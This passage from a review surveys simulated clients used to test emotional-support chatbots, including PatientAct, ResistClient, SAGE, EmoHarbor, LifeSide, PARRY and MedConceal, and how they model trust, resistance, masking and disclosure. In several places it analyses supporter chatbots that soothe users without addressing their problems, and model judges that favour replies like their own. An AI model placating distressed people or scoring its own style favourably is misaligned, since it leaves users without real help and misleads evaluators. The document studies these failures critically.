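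It is also unclear whether a language model would change a client's trust level as a human annotator would. Srivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assign trust levels without any training on the task, and it matched the annotators 23% of the time. A much smaller model trained on the annotations matched them 89% of the time. GPT-4o also ran the PatientAct clients in the evaluation by Sabour and colleagues, so its low agreement with the annotators is not encouraging, though reading trust in a transcript is a different task from deciding how an invented client's trust changes.

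### What the raters preferred

For the evaluation, Sabour and colleagues wrote 40 clinical situations with an expert, half about depression and half about anxiety. PatientAct and three other simulators, including Patient-Ψ, each played all 40 with the same artificial therapist for fifteen turns. Raters with a background in psychology scored half of the 160 conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them, and a model judge scored all of them. Sabour and colleagues also tested PatientAct with parts removed. The two scores most relevant to concealment, each from 1 to 5, came out as follows:

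| Simulated client | Disclosure pace, people | Disclosure pace, model judge | Resistance, people | Resistance, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientAct | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.82 | 3.25 |
| PatientAct, all items available at any trust level | 3.22 | 4.33 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| PatientAct, whole profile in the instructions | 3.40 | 4.38 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| PatientAct, no choice of reaction, behaviour or resistance | 3.75 | 4.75 | 2.98 | 3.45 |
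| Patient-Ψ | 3.65 | 4.60 | 3.02 | 2.98 |

The human raters preferred the full version on all five qualities they scored. Resistance dropped most when the client model was given the whole profile. This suggests that a model tends to reveal secrets included in its instructions, and that withholding them works better than asking the model not to reveal them.

Relying on the model judge would have led to a different design, because it scored the version without the reaction, behaviour and resistance steps higher on all five qualities. Its correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.37. Wang and colleagues had a similar result when they used GPT-4 as a judge, as it gave plain GPT-4 the highest scores for realism.

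The human scores are better evidence, but they rest on the same assumption as the simulator. The rating guide gives the top mark for pace only to clients who share more deeply after moments that build trust, which is what PatientAct's thresholds produce. That expectation is reasonable, but the raters were checking the conversations against it rather than against real clients. *The Average Patient* (2026) notes that clinicians' ratings of plausibility are the main way of judging such simulators, and reports that simulated patients remain less varied than real respondents even with published personas. Each transcript can be plausible even when the whole set is too uniform. The benchmark PSI-Bench later compared Patient-Ψ with people.

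The evaluation also provides little evidence about supporters A and B. Neither kind of supporter took part, because Sabour and colleagues told their therapist not to reassure prematurely or suggest action plans.

### ResistClient and motives for resisting

In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that instructions alone can make a language model act difficult, because its training has made it agreeable. They therefore trained a model, ResistClient, to play clients who resist.

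DeepSeek-V3.2 drew up a 5Ps profile for each client in 1,849 Chinese counselling conversations. Where the counsellor's words might plausibly provoke the client, it rewrote the client's reply to show resistance and adjusted up to three turns after it. This produced 1,761 conversations with resistance, in which each client reply has a label and a short explanation of its motive. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, was trained on these conversations to produce a reaction, a reply and a reason.

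A second stage trained it to reason before replying. The model reflects on the profile, works out the client's state of mind at that moment, and decides how the client will react. Four professional counsellors scored samples of each step ($r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$), the reply ($r_4$), and whether the reply matched the decision ($r_5$). The rewards for the four parts of the output were

$$\bigl(r_1,\ \ r_2,\ \ r_3 + r_5,\ \ r_4 + r_5\bigr),$$

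so a decision to resist followed by a cheerful, helpful reply would lose marks on both of the last two parts. Each step also shares in the rewards of the steps after it.

In a published example, a woman is exhausted by work and has believed since childhood that strong people cope alone. When the counsellor suggests asking for help, she links help with weakness in her private reasoning and replies that the counsellor may not understand her situation. The counsellor tries to redefine strength, which upsets her more. She re-engages when the counsellor praises how hard she works, and admits that talking to people helps but doesn't fix the cause. The counsellor then suggests speaking to the people who put her under pressure. She avoids the suggestion, the counsellor drops the subject, and she talks happily about time with her daughter.

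Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as a counsellor adapting well. But the counsellor may also be starting to soothe the client without resolving anything, since her resistance disappears once the counsellor stops raising the cause of her stress. Supporter A would provoke very little resistance from the man who has lost his job by never mentioning his family. A low rate of resistance alone is therefore poor evidence that a supporter helps, and Liu and colleagues had counsellors rate progress separately. Among the eight supporters they tested, the model that provoked the most resistance, in 52% of client turns, also had the lowest rating for progress, so none of them had yet gained by avoiding hard subjects.

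ResistClient resists more than the simulated clients it was compared with. In full sessions, 61% of its replies were cooperative, against 88% for Patient-Ψ, and the counsellors rated it more realistic (2.39 against 1.87 out of 3). But the same four counsellors checked the training labels, scored the replies used for training and graded the results. ResistClient also had no natural rate of resistance to match, because public datasets tend to leave out difficult exchanges, as Liu and colleagues point out. Its lower cooperation makes it more challenging, but it may or may not make it more like a real client.

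### Resistance and masking

Liu and colleagues define resistance as behaviour that avoids or reduces disclosure the counsellor has asked for, because disclosure would be uncomfortable. Resistance is usually visible, while masking is not. If the man snaps that his family is none of the chatbot's business, anyone can see that he is upset, and a supporter can respond by slowing down or changing the subject. If he says "thanks, that really helps" while feeling as ashamed as before, nothing in the sentence shows his shame, and when the masking is good, a supporter has no sign of distress to respond to.

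The two overlap in the client who agrees in order to be left alone, and each of the three designs has a version of this client. In Patient-Ψ, a client with the pleasing style plays down symptoms and agrees readily, even without understanding or believing what the therapist has said. This is the closest Patient-Ψ comes to masking, but the style stays the same for the whole session, whatever the therapist does. The students could choose their patients' styles and picked this one for only 2 of their 26 sessions.

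PatientAct's version is compliance without engagement. Because the simulator stores its choice, an evaluator can distinguish an empty "yes, you're right" from an identically worded sincere one. But the simulator can choose this form of agreement only after it has chosen to resist, which its instructions make likely when the supporter touches a blocked topic or when a strong reaction coincides with low trust. Supporter A's gentle reassurance might not meet either condition, and the man's thanks would then be recorded as a simple response.

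In ResistClient's training data, compliant resistance is the most common kind of resistance, at 1,277 of about 3,350 cases. Liu and colleagues relate this to a preference for harmony and respect for authority in Chinese counselling, though DeepSeek chose where to place the resistance. DeepSeek at first kept mistaking real cooperation for compliant resistance, and its agreement with the counsellors was only 0.58. Liu and colleagues then narrowed the definition to cases where apparent cooperation actively hinders the counsellor's attempt to explore, which helped raise agreement to 0.72. Under that definition, the man's polite thanks to supporter A might not count as compliant resistance, because A isn't trying to explore anything.

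Visible resistance scores higher in the evaluations. In Sabour and colleagues' rating guide, a client who agrees with everything gets the lowest mark for resistance, and Liu and colleagues' counsellors gave higher marks for stronger, more typical displays of the intended type. A simulated client that hid its distress perfectly behind agreement would score badly on both scales. All three designs can produce masking, but PatientAct and ResistClient mostly produce resistance, and their designers selected for it.

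## Simulators that write a private thought before each reply

In some simulators, a language model makes up the client's reaction to each message from the supporter. It writes a short private thought as the client, then bases the client's reply on it. PatientAct instead picks the reaction from a list, and ResistClient learned its reactions from edited counselling sessions. ResistClient also reasons before it replies, but the simulators in this section use the private thoughts to grade the supporter as well.

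A written thought can express more than a choice from a fixed list of reactions. For example, it can show that a man is both touched by a chatbot's kindness and ashamed of needing it, which none of PatientAct's seven reactions quite fits. The drawback is that the update rule depends on how the model interprets its instructions, so their content matters a lot.

### SAGE: a hidden intention and an emotion score

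SAGE is the simulator that Zhang and colleagues at Tencent built for *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Each client has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A language model creates the persona from some character traits, an age and three things the person might say to friends, adding an occupation, hobbies and a way of speaking. The hidden intention is one of eight, including getting advice that really helps, receiving sincere praise, being listened to, and hearing that one is not at fault.

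The model then writes the background, which covers what happened, what the client thought at each point, and what the client has already tried. The background must also specify which kinds of reply will fit the hidden intention and make the client's emotion rise, and which will miss it and make the emotion fall. So the model has largely decided how the client will respond to comfort or advice before the supporter writes anything.

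During the conversation, SAGE keeps an emotion score $e$ between 0 and 100. In the notation of the test loop, with $m_t$ for the private thoughts, one turn is

$$(m_t, \Delta_t) = U(e_{t-1},\, r_t,\, D_{t-1},\, P), \qquad -10 \le \Delta_t \le 10,$$

$$e_t = e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad w_t = C(e_t,\, m_t,\, r_t,\, D_{t-1},\, P).$$

In the first step, the model infers what the supporter meant, whether the reply fits the hidden intention, what the client is thinking and how the client feels about the reply. It then gives the change in score, $\Delta_t$. In the second step, it chooses an attitude, an aim and a tone, and writes the client's words. The client can thank the supporter and leave if the score reaches 100, and says goodbye because the conversation has gone so badly if it falls below 10.

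Suppose the hidden intention of the man who has lost his job is to hear that he is not at fault. Under the rules written in advance, reassurance would probably raise his emotion score and pressure to act would lower it. From a score of 40, where one published example starts, supporter A could reach 100 with six replies that each earn the maximum. If his job, family and secret stayed the same but his hidden intention were to get advice that really helps, the same reassurance might lower his score by ten points each time, and he would leave after four replies.

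SAGE can therefore detect when a supporter soothes the client without resolving the problem in the second version, but would reward this in the first. Of the 100 test scenarios, 49 have an intention that a supporter could satisfy without addressing the client's problem, such as a wish for praise, empathy or agreement. Such intentions are reasonable in a test of whether a chatbot makes people feel understood, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure. But the score measures enjoyment and engagement, so a high final score doesn't mean that the client's distress has gone.

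SAGE also conceals less than the term "hidden intention" suggests. The client may hint at its needs but must not actively reveal the intention, so the supporter has to work out what sort of help the client wants. The client shows its feelings more openly, because the client model receives both the score and the thoughts and is instructed to give positive feedback when the score is high and negative feedback when it is low. Thanking the supporter warmly at a score of 20 would violate these instructions.

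A reply that raises the score more can still lead the client to disclose less. Zhang and colleagues show how four chatbots answered a client who goes to many events but feels that something is missing. GPT-4o-Latest gently reflected the feeling back, which raised the score from 40 to 50, but the client more or less repeated the complaint. OpenAI's o3 sent a long list of possible "gaps" and exercises. The score rose only to 45, but the client described being rejected on a blind date. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to missing data, and the score fell to 30, yet the annoyed client mentioned coming home to an empty house. A test that counted disclosure would have ranked these replies differently, although one exchange per chatbot is too little to show a pattern.

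### What the correlation of 0.82 compares

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between SAGE's emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about whether a helper understands, respects and is honest with a client. No person filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated clients, then read their private thoughts and rated, from the client's point of view, how far the client agreed with 12 statements from a short version of the inventory.

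One model writes the private thoughts and the change in score in the same step, so the correlation mainly shows that the score changes match the thoughts written just before them. Zhang and colleagues were right to check this, since a simulator whose thoughts contradicted its scores would be hard to use. But the correlation is not evidence that real clients would have felt the same way.

In another check, DeepSeek-V3 read the conversations without the private thoughts and rated how natural and attentive the chatbot was and how connected the client would feel. These ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the emotion score, nearly as high as before. So a model reading only the visible words could largely reproduce the comparison between chatbots, as one would expect if the clients usually say what they feel. The thoughts and words may still diverge in individual conversations, which an overall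 correlation could easily miss.

In a third check, four human annotators read 100 points in the conversations and judged whether the client's emotion should rise or fall. SAGE agreed with each annotator 85% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time. But the annotators had the same information as SAGE, including the background's rules about which replies make the client feel better. They could confirm that the model had applied the rules sensibly, but not that the rules describe any real person. They also judged only the direction of each change, so the check can't show whether a rise should be eight points or two.

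Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten chatbots with different models playing the client. The chatbots' average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5, 63.9 with the version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons first, and 64.8 with GPT-4o. In spot checks, GPT-4o gave high scores to bare reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave low scores to generic comfort that did not analyse the cause. Whether soothing counts as improvement therefore depends partly on which model plays the client.

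The rankings were more consistent, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 for each pair of client models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test should use several client models. That would help to expose a lenient client, but the models' results would still agree if they shared the same error about what comforts people. The choice of client model also affects how chatbots behave, because a method called RLVER trains a chatbot on SAGE's score.

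### EmoHarbor: a thinker, a talker and an evaluator

In EmoHarbor, Ye and colleagues divide the client's work among three model roles. The thinker writes the client's private reaction to the supporter's latest reply, and the talker turns that reaction into the client's next message. After the conversation, the evaluator reads the record and scores the supporter as the client would. GPT-4o plays the thinker and the talker, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, plays the evaluator. EmoHarbor has two memories, and all three roles use the private one.

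The 100 Chinese client profiles started as questionnaire answers from real people. Ye and colleagues removed identifying details and used language models to add personality, habits, goals and a script. Like SAGE's background, the script describes how the client is likely to react to different kinds of reply.

The thinker must write one to three short sentences on whether the reply addressed the client's emotion, whether the conversation is making progress, and whether the client wants to continue. Its instructions include samples such as "This didn't solve my problem" and "I felt cared for". After supporter A's fourth reassurance, the thinker might write that A is kind but the man still doesn't know what to tell his wife. This would explicitly record that A soothed him without resolving his problem. SAGE could write a similar thought, but must then reduce it to one number.

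The evaluator keeps the two apart as well. Among its ten marks, each from 1 to 5, are separate ones for problem resolution and mood improvement. These separate marks do distinguish some chatbots:

| Supporter and language of the profiles | Problem resolution | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Chinese | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | 3.42 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5, English | 3.19 | 3.06 |
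| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 3.06 | 3.28 |

In both languages, GPT-5 scored higher on problem resolution and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on mood. The differences are modest and come from a model judge's scores, but a single score for the client's emotion would have hidden them. EmoHarbor's "problem resolution" is narrower than lasting relief or progress. The top mark requires concrete, actionable help, so the man could give full marks for a good plan even if he never spoke to his family.

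EmoHarbor is less suited to masking. Its talker is meant to express the private state, and Ye and colleagues tell it to react as a real person would. It may object, complain or say nothing, but it should avoid "cooperative" or "performative" replies. This is a sensible remedy for language models that agree with everything, but it also discourages the most ordinary way of hiding disappointment, which is to say thanks anyway.

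In 50 sampled dialogues, human judges judged which simulator's dialogue looked more human. They chose the full simulator more often than a version with no thinker, and 64% of the time over one with a simpler profile. This is evidence that the thinker helps produce a convincing client, but it doesn't show that the private thoughts were accurate.

In EmoHarbor, a conversation lasts at most 15 turns, but the client can leave earlier, and Ye and colleagues treat early departure as a sign that the supporter has failed. In SAGE, a client who leaves at a score of 100 counts as a success. The man's "thanks, I feel better" after six turns could therefore count for supporter A in SAGE and against A in EmoHarbor's record of how long clients stay. EmoHarbor's evaluator, Qwen3-235B, gave its highest average score for the Chinese profiles to Qwen3-235B as a supporter (4.13, against 4.12 for Gemini 2.5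 Pro). Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's training in Chinese helped, but a judge may also favour replies that resemble its own.

The supporter may also know more than the two memories imply. Its published instructions end with a space for the user's personal information. If that space holds the full profile, the supporter starts with facts that a stranger would have to draw out of the man, which makes the test easier than a real conversation.

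### Evidence from people's ratings

EmoHarbor has better human evidence than SAGE, because Ye and colleagues collected conversations in which people talked about their own problems. More than 600 people filled in a questionnaire, and the team chose 50 who had used language models before, had a clear personal issue to discuss and were psychologically stable. The participants attended a training session and studied the rating guidelines. Each then talked to five chatbots in random order, without knowing which was which. They spent at least ten turns with each chatbot and rated it straight afterwards. The team then interviewed participants and excluded those who had not taken the task seriously, which left 183 conversations.

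Four model judges then tried to predict the ratings, with and without the profile and the states that the thinker had inferred. For problem resolution, the correlations were:

| Model judge | Text only | With profile | With profile and inferred states |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

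The inferred states helped all four judges. They added more than the profile did for every judge except Qwen3-235B, for which the profile added more. Even the best correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained ($1 - 0.57^2 \approx 0.68$), which Ye and colleagues attribute partly to how subjective such ratings are. The four improvements are not independent evidence, since every judge used the same inferred states and the same ratings.

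The simplest interpretation is that people's reactions to a chatbot depend on who they are and what they want, and that a model can infer some of this. Alternatively, the inferred states may work mainly as careful notes on the transcript, because the thinker is told to consider at every turn whether the reply has helped with the problem, and the judge then has to rate how much the conversation helped with it. Ye and colleagues could test this second explanation by giving the judge notes of the same length from an outside observer who doesn't try to imagine the participant's feelings. If those notes helped just as much, simulating an inner life would explain little of the improvement.

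On either explanation, this is evidence about states the thinker inferred, not states that participants hid. The thinker had only the profile and the conversation. If a participant had hidden a fear from the chatbot and left no trace of it in the questionnaire, the thinker could at best have guessed it. The ratings would not have revealed a mistake, because they recorded only what participants thought of the chatbot.

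The participants also differed from the clients for whom masking matters most. Ye and colleagues chose stable people for good ethical reasons, but presumably few of them were hiding suicidal thoughts for fear of being put in hospital. Rating each chatbot straight after the conversation also favours comfort that lasts only an evening. The man, for example, could honestly have given supporter A a high mark for mood and still woken at four the next morning as usual.

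### LifeSide: a thought filtered before the client speaks

In LifeSide, Wu and colleagues ask for the client's thoughts to differ from what the client says. The benchmark has 2,000 invented people, each with a profile based on census data and a history of two to three years. A typical history contains 57 conversations, so the client can mention an old quarrel or a failed exam that the supporter should remember.

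A manager model picks the subject of each session and the pressures acting on the client. The client model writes the hidden thought and filters it into a visible line, which another model answers. A critic model then compares the thought, the visible line and the answer, and the benchmark keeps only the turns that pass.

The man's hidden thought might be that he is terrified his wife will ring the office and wishes someone would help him tell her first, while he types, "Work's been a bit odd lately, but thanks for listening." SAGE and EmoHarbor would tend to let the fear show in his reply. LifeSide can store the fear without showing it, so it can represent a client who is both polite and distressed.

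How well this works depends on the critic. It can catch a cheerful reply that the client model wrote without using the hidden thought, but a client who masks distress well would give the same kind of reply. A strict critic might therefore delete the most convincing cases, while a lax one would let through mistakes that look like masking.

To test emotional companionship, Wu and colleagues have the supporter talk for several turns with a simulated client whose hidden thoughts keep changing. The model judge, which can see those thoughts, gives six marks from 0 to 5:

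| Dimension | What earns the top mark |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Warm support, without judgment, that is closely attuned to the client's emotion |
| Cause recall | A precise and suitably cautious link between the emotion and past events, pressures or relationships |
| Personal alignment | Support that fits the client's history, preferences and boundaries |
| Regulation | Help with calming down, seeing the situation differently and finding realistic next steps |
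| Autonomy support | Options and trade-offs, with no pressure on the client to choose one |
| Collaboration | A working relationship in which the client takes an active part |

Supporter A could do well on empathy and autonomy, but would lose marks for cause recall and regulation if it never asked what lay behind "a bit odd". Supporter B would do better on those two measures if it learned about the job. Premature advice also loses marks under the guide, so B would have to let the man talk before suggesting a plan.

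The marks all describe what the supporter did and don't measure how far the client's hidden distress fell. The judge uses the hidden thoughts to see what the supporter should have picked up. This may detect comfort that misses the point better than a distress score would, because the judge can see the need that the supporter failed to meet. But a supporter could earn high marks while the man's fear of being found out stayed the same, or middling marks with a clumsy question that led him to tell his wife.

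The nine models that worked from the visible history scored low, averaging 29% of the maximum, from 22% for Hy3-preview to 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5. To save money, Wu and colleagues tested only the first 100 clients, and several of the models were small, cheap versions, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest chatbots now available would perform.

The baseline model's average marks were 2.00 for empathy, 1.52 for regulation and only 0.85 for cause recall. Adding Mem0, a system that stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves them when they seem relevant, raised cause recall to 1.07 but lowered regulation to 0.94. Six other ways of retrieving past information had much the same effect. The chatbots found the cause of someone's distress slightly more often, but this evidently didn't make them better at helping with it.

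The baseline model recognised only 42% of the time that the client needed support. Masking may explain the low scores, since the supporter never sees the hidden thoughts, but supporters may also have missed distress that was plain in the client's words, as many therapists did in Hatfield's study. To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues would need to run the same conversations with clients who say the hidden thoughts aloud. If the scores stayed low, masking would not be the main obstacle.

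The judge may also be wrong about what the hidden thoughts call for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge lacks a counsellor's sensitivity to highly implicit needs and psychological defences, which the filter is supposed to produce. They also warn that their synthetic clients cannot fully capture the emotional volatility of real people, and they plan to compare them with authentic conversations.

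### Private evaluations learned from real logs

SAGE, EmoHarbor and LifeSide all prompt a general-purpose model to generate a client's thoughts. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) instead train smaller models on records of real people using ChatGPT. Before each message, their simulated user writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last answer, which includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment of whether the assistant followed instructions, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and brief feedback.

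The private evaluation can be harsher than the message. In one example, a simulated user wants help with a browser extension and thinks the assistant has misunderstood. The user privately gives a rating of 2 out of 5 but writes only "try something different". Emotional-support simulators need the same kind of gap between thought and message, although the user in this example has little to feel ashamed of.

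The training data pair real user messages with private thoughts written by a model. Naous and colleagues took about 136,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. For each user message after the first, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversation, including that message, and write the evaluation that the user had probably made just before typing it. This produced almost 239,000 private evaluations. About 14% contained a critique, 1% contained praise, and the rest were neutral.

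Using the user's actual words keeps these evaluations closer to real behaviour than inventing a thought for an imaginary client. But those words are poor evidence of masking. If a disappointed user politely changes the subject, Gemini has only the subject change and its own opinion of the answer to go on. If a disappointed user typed "thanks, that helps", the instructions would lead Gemini to label the reaction as praise.

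Naous and colleagues also tested the ratings on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing that the human users had rated. Across three sizes of Gemma, an open model from Google, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained versions instructed to act as users. The advantage was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Training on real logs seems to help small models most, at least on these tasks.

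Writing out a thought improved the simulated user's messages more than its ratings. Naous and colleagues trained versions of a simulator, all the same size, to produce different parts of the evaluation, and compared their ratings with Gemini's labels. The version that produced only a rating had a correlation of 0.45. Adding the thought lowered this slightly, to 0.43, and producing all five parts also lowered it slightly. But the full version wrote messages whose vocabulary, length and grammar were closer to those of real users. This is a reason for caution about SAGE and EmoHarbor, where a fluent private thought can make the score that follows look better supported than it is. However, EmoHarbor's inferred states improved predictions of people's ratings, so the value of a written thought may depend on the model and the task.

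The private evaluation also made the simulated users more reserved. At the turns where real users had criticised the assistant, the largest simulator without private evaluations criticised it 61% of the time, and the one with them 56% of the time. Naous and colleagues suggest that writing thoughts first makes a simulator more cautious about complaining. This was an error here, because the real users had complained, but it might suit a designer who wants a simulated client that masks its distress.

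None of these data come from emotional support. Someone whose code doesn't run has little reason to hide it and can usually tell within a minute whether the answer worked, but the man who has lost his job may not know for weeks whether a conversation helped him. To train a simulator of him in the same way, researchers would need people in distress to record how they felt at each turn of a conversation, without showing the chatbot, and again some weeks later.

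## Rules that control masking, disclosure and relapse

When a language model makes up a client's private reactions, the same reply from a supporter can affect the client differently in different runs. To set in advance when a client hides something, discloses it or relapses, designers can use an approach much older than language models and keep the hidden state outside the model that writes the client's messages. A separate program stores the state, updates it by explicit rules, and passes the client model only what it needs for the next message.

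### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoid beliefs. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes the patient as a 28-year-old post office clerk who attacked a bookie over an unpaid bet and now fears that gangsters will take revenge. An interviewer typed questions, and the program answered mostly with ready-made replies.

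The hidden state was three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, each from 0 to 20. The program searched every message for signs of ill will. A physical threat raised fear, and an attempt to humiliate or control the patient raised anger. For either variable $v$, the rule was

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + k\,(20 - v_{t-1}),$$

where $k$ depends on the provocation. If $k$ were 0.5 (an invented value), a first insult would raise anger from 0 to 10 and a second from 10 to 15. Each rise in fear or anger also raised mistrust. After every exchange, anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05, so ten points of anger would wear off in ten calm exchanges and ten points of fear in about 33. Mistrust never fell all the way back, because each provocation also raised the lowest level it could return to.

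These three values set the tone of the replies. The patient counterattacked when anger dominated and became evasive when fear and mistrust dominated. The interviewer normally saw only the replies, but could have the program print the values after each one.

PARRY's simulated patient, a clerk, withheld his story more than he masked his feelings. He hinted at his trouble to find out whether the interviewer was interested and safe to tell. While he told the story, his fear could not fall below 5, so he could talk freely and still be afraid.

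Psychiatrists and computer scientists who read transcripts could not tell the program from real paranoid patients (Colby and Hilf, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?*, 1972). This result only weakly supports the program's rules. Colby and colleagues call their numbers "somewhat arbitrarily selected", and the program might have fooled the same judges if its fear had faded twice as fast. Simulating paranoia also made the program's failures harder to notice. When it failed to understand a question, it could return to the bookies, which looked like the rigid thinking of a paranoid patient.

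### Controlling what the client model knows

In current designs, a language model writes the client's words, and rules limit what it can write about. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Evoke-Sim, which tests chatbots that help people stop smoking through motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. Each of Evoke-Sim's 83 profiles comes from a real smoker's conversation with a chatbot and lists the smoker's background, reasons to quit, barriers to quitting and acceptable next steps.

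One controller stores the stage of the conversation and moves it forward by fixed rules:

- The first stage ends once the client has voiced at least one reason to quit and one barrier.
- The second ends when a "change score" reaches 3. The score rises when the client speaks in favour of change and falls when the client speaks against it, over the last ten turns.
- The third ends in success if the client commits to quitting or cutting down after discussing next steps.

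The client gives up if the first stage takes more than ten turns, if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early, or if the change score falls too low. The client never returns to an earlier stage.

A second controller decides what the client can reveal. The client model starts with only the background and gets at most one new item per turn, and only if the counsellor has asked for that kind of item. A counsellor who asks for three or more kinds at once gets nothing new. If the counsellor confronts the client, the client responds with a refusal or with an objection based on a barrier it has already mentioned. Two of the three counsellors that Zhu and colleagues tested saw only the client's one-sentence reply, and the third also received signals from the simulator's internal state.

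Zhu and colleagues report that Evoke-Sim disclosed less information too early, invented less, and distinguished good counsellors from bad ones better than a client model that had the whole profile from the start. The controllers are less mechanical than they look, because they act on labels that language models give to each message. The change score also depends on the client's own words, so Evoke-Sim can hide facts but cannot represent masking. A smoker who says "I really want to quit" to please the counsellor raises the score as much as one who means it.

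In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), the program withholds each hidden fact from the client model until the patient's trust reaches a threshold and a specific condition for revealing the fact is met. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays level when they are neutral, and falls when they are dismissive. The program also removes unrevealed facts from the profile before another model uses it to update the patient's memory of the consultation, which keeps the facts from leaking through that memory.

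Sabour and colleagues also made the disclosure thresholds in PatientAct depend on the topic, so the two designs are similar. But an opening condition can be more specific than a threshold. For example, a client may hide suicidal thoughts even from a trusted therapist, so a designer could require the clinician to explain what would happen after a disclosure before the client reveals them.

The rest of this patient's behaviour comes from a language model and a learning algorithm rather than rules. The language model updates the patient's feelings and attitude, and the algorithm picks one of 672 combinations of feeling, attitude, kind of reply and strength. The algorithm learns from an evaluator's scores for how well earlier replies fitted the patient and the conversation. If the evaluator treats masking as inconsistency, the algorithm may learn to avoid cheerful replies when the patient is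 distressed.

Withholding text from the client model is safer than telling the model not to reveal it, but such instructions can work fairly well. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra a full patient profile in which every fact had a disclosure level, such as "only if asked directly". Psychology experts flagged excessive disclosure in 3 of 30 interviews, compared with 11 of 30 when the same model played the patient from the raw case notes. The profiles also differed from the notes in other ways, so the disclosure levels may not explain the whole improvement. Three in 30 is still a high rate for a test of concealment, because one leaked sentence can give away the answer.

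### Expert rules and deliberate under-reporting

*PUPPET* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient for training therapists, with expert-written rules for the patient's mental state. The rules move the patient from one state to another when the trainee's actions meet certain logical conditions, and the new state shapes the patient's reply. For the man who has lost his job, an invented rule might move him from "guarded" to "ashamed but talking" if the trainee asks about his family and has not dismissed his feelings. A companion program uses the same chain of rules to explain the effects of what the trainee did.

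This makes an error easy to find. If the man opens up too early, an expert can identify the rule responsible and change it, which is much harder with a paragraph of instructions to a language model. PUPPET outperformed its comparison systems on clinical faithfulness in three scenarios. But the rules take work to write, and Mohta and colleagues point out that more varied patients and conversations might need many more of them.

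None of the designs so far has a setting for lying. MentalAED, a simulator of psychiatric intake interviews, does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake*, give each patient a strategy of concealment, exaggeration or frankness, which can vary by topic. The simulator also stores trust and stress, both between 0 and 1. With $u_t$ for the interviewer's message, the update is

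$$S_{t+1} = S_t + \lambda\,\psi(u_t), \qquad S_t = (\text{trust}_t,\ \text{stress}_t).$$

Here $\psi$ is a model's reading of the message and $\lambda$ is the patient's sensitivity. Empathy raises trust, and pressure raises stress. Under enough stress, the patient becomes vague and contradicts earlier answers.

The interviewing model has no access to the strategy. It keeps a suspicion score and asks probing questions when the score passes a threshold. With this reasoning switched on, the system judged the severity of patients' conditions correctly 76% of the time, against 50% for an interviewer that asked its questions in a fixed order. This suggests that follow-up questions can overcome masking, at least in this simulator. But the reasoning interviewer also adapted its questions in other ways, and the comparison included frank patients as well as deceptive ones.

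The breakdown rule also makes concealment easier to catch, because an alert interviewer can notice when a patient contradicts himself under pressure. But the man who has lost his job has been hiding it at breakfast for weeks, and he might answer ten questions about the office without a slip. A test built on this rule would favour supporters that press people, although many real clients would respond to pressure by saying less.

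### MedConceal and gradual disclosure

MedConceal, the medical benchmark that marks each worry as hidden, revealed or addressed, uses a more gradual rule. Han and colleagues score every message from the clinician on ten features, including emotional responsiveness, space for the patient to talk, and attempts to draw out concerns. A trained formula combines these scores with the overlap between the clinician's words and the worry to give a value $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The simulator then updates its evidence $E$ that the patient would reveal the worry:

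$$E_{t+1} = \alpha E_t + (1-\alpha)\,p_t.$$

The client reveals the worry when the evidence $E$ reaches a high threshold, or stays above a lower one for several turns. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.7$ and $p_t = 0.8$, evidence starting from zero would rise to 0.24, 0.41, 0.53 and 0.61. With a threshold of 0.6, the client would reveal the worry on the fourth good question, so one lucky question isn't enough. Questions that run through the benchmark's categories ("is it money, or are you afraid?") add no evidence. Evidence can fall again after a poor reply, but a revealed worry never becomes hidden again, and a worry marked as addressed never returns.

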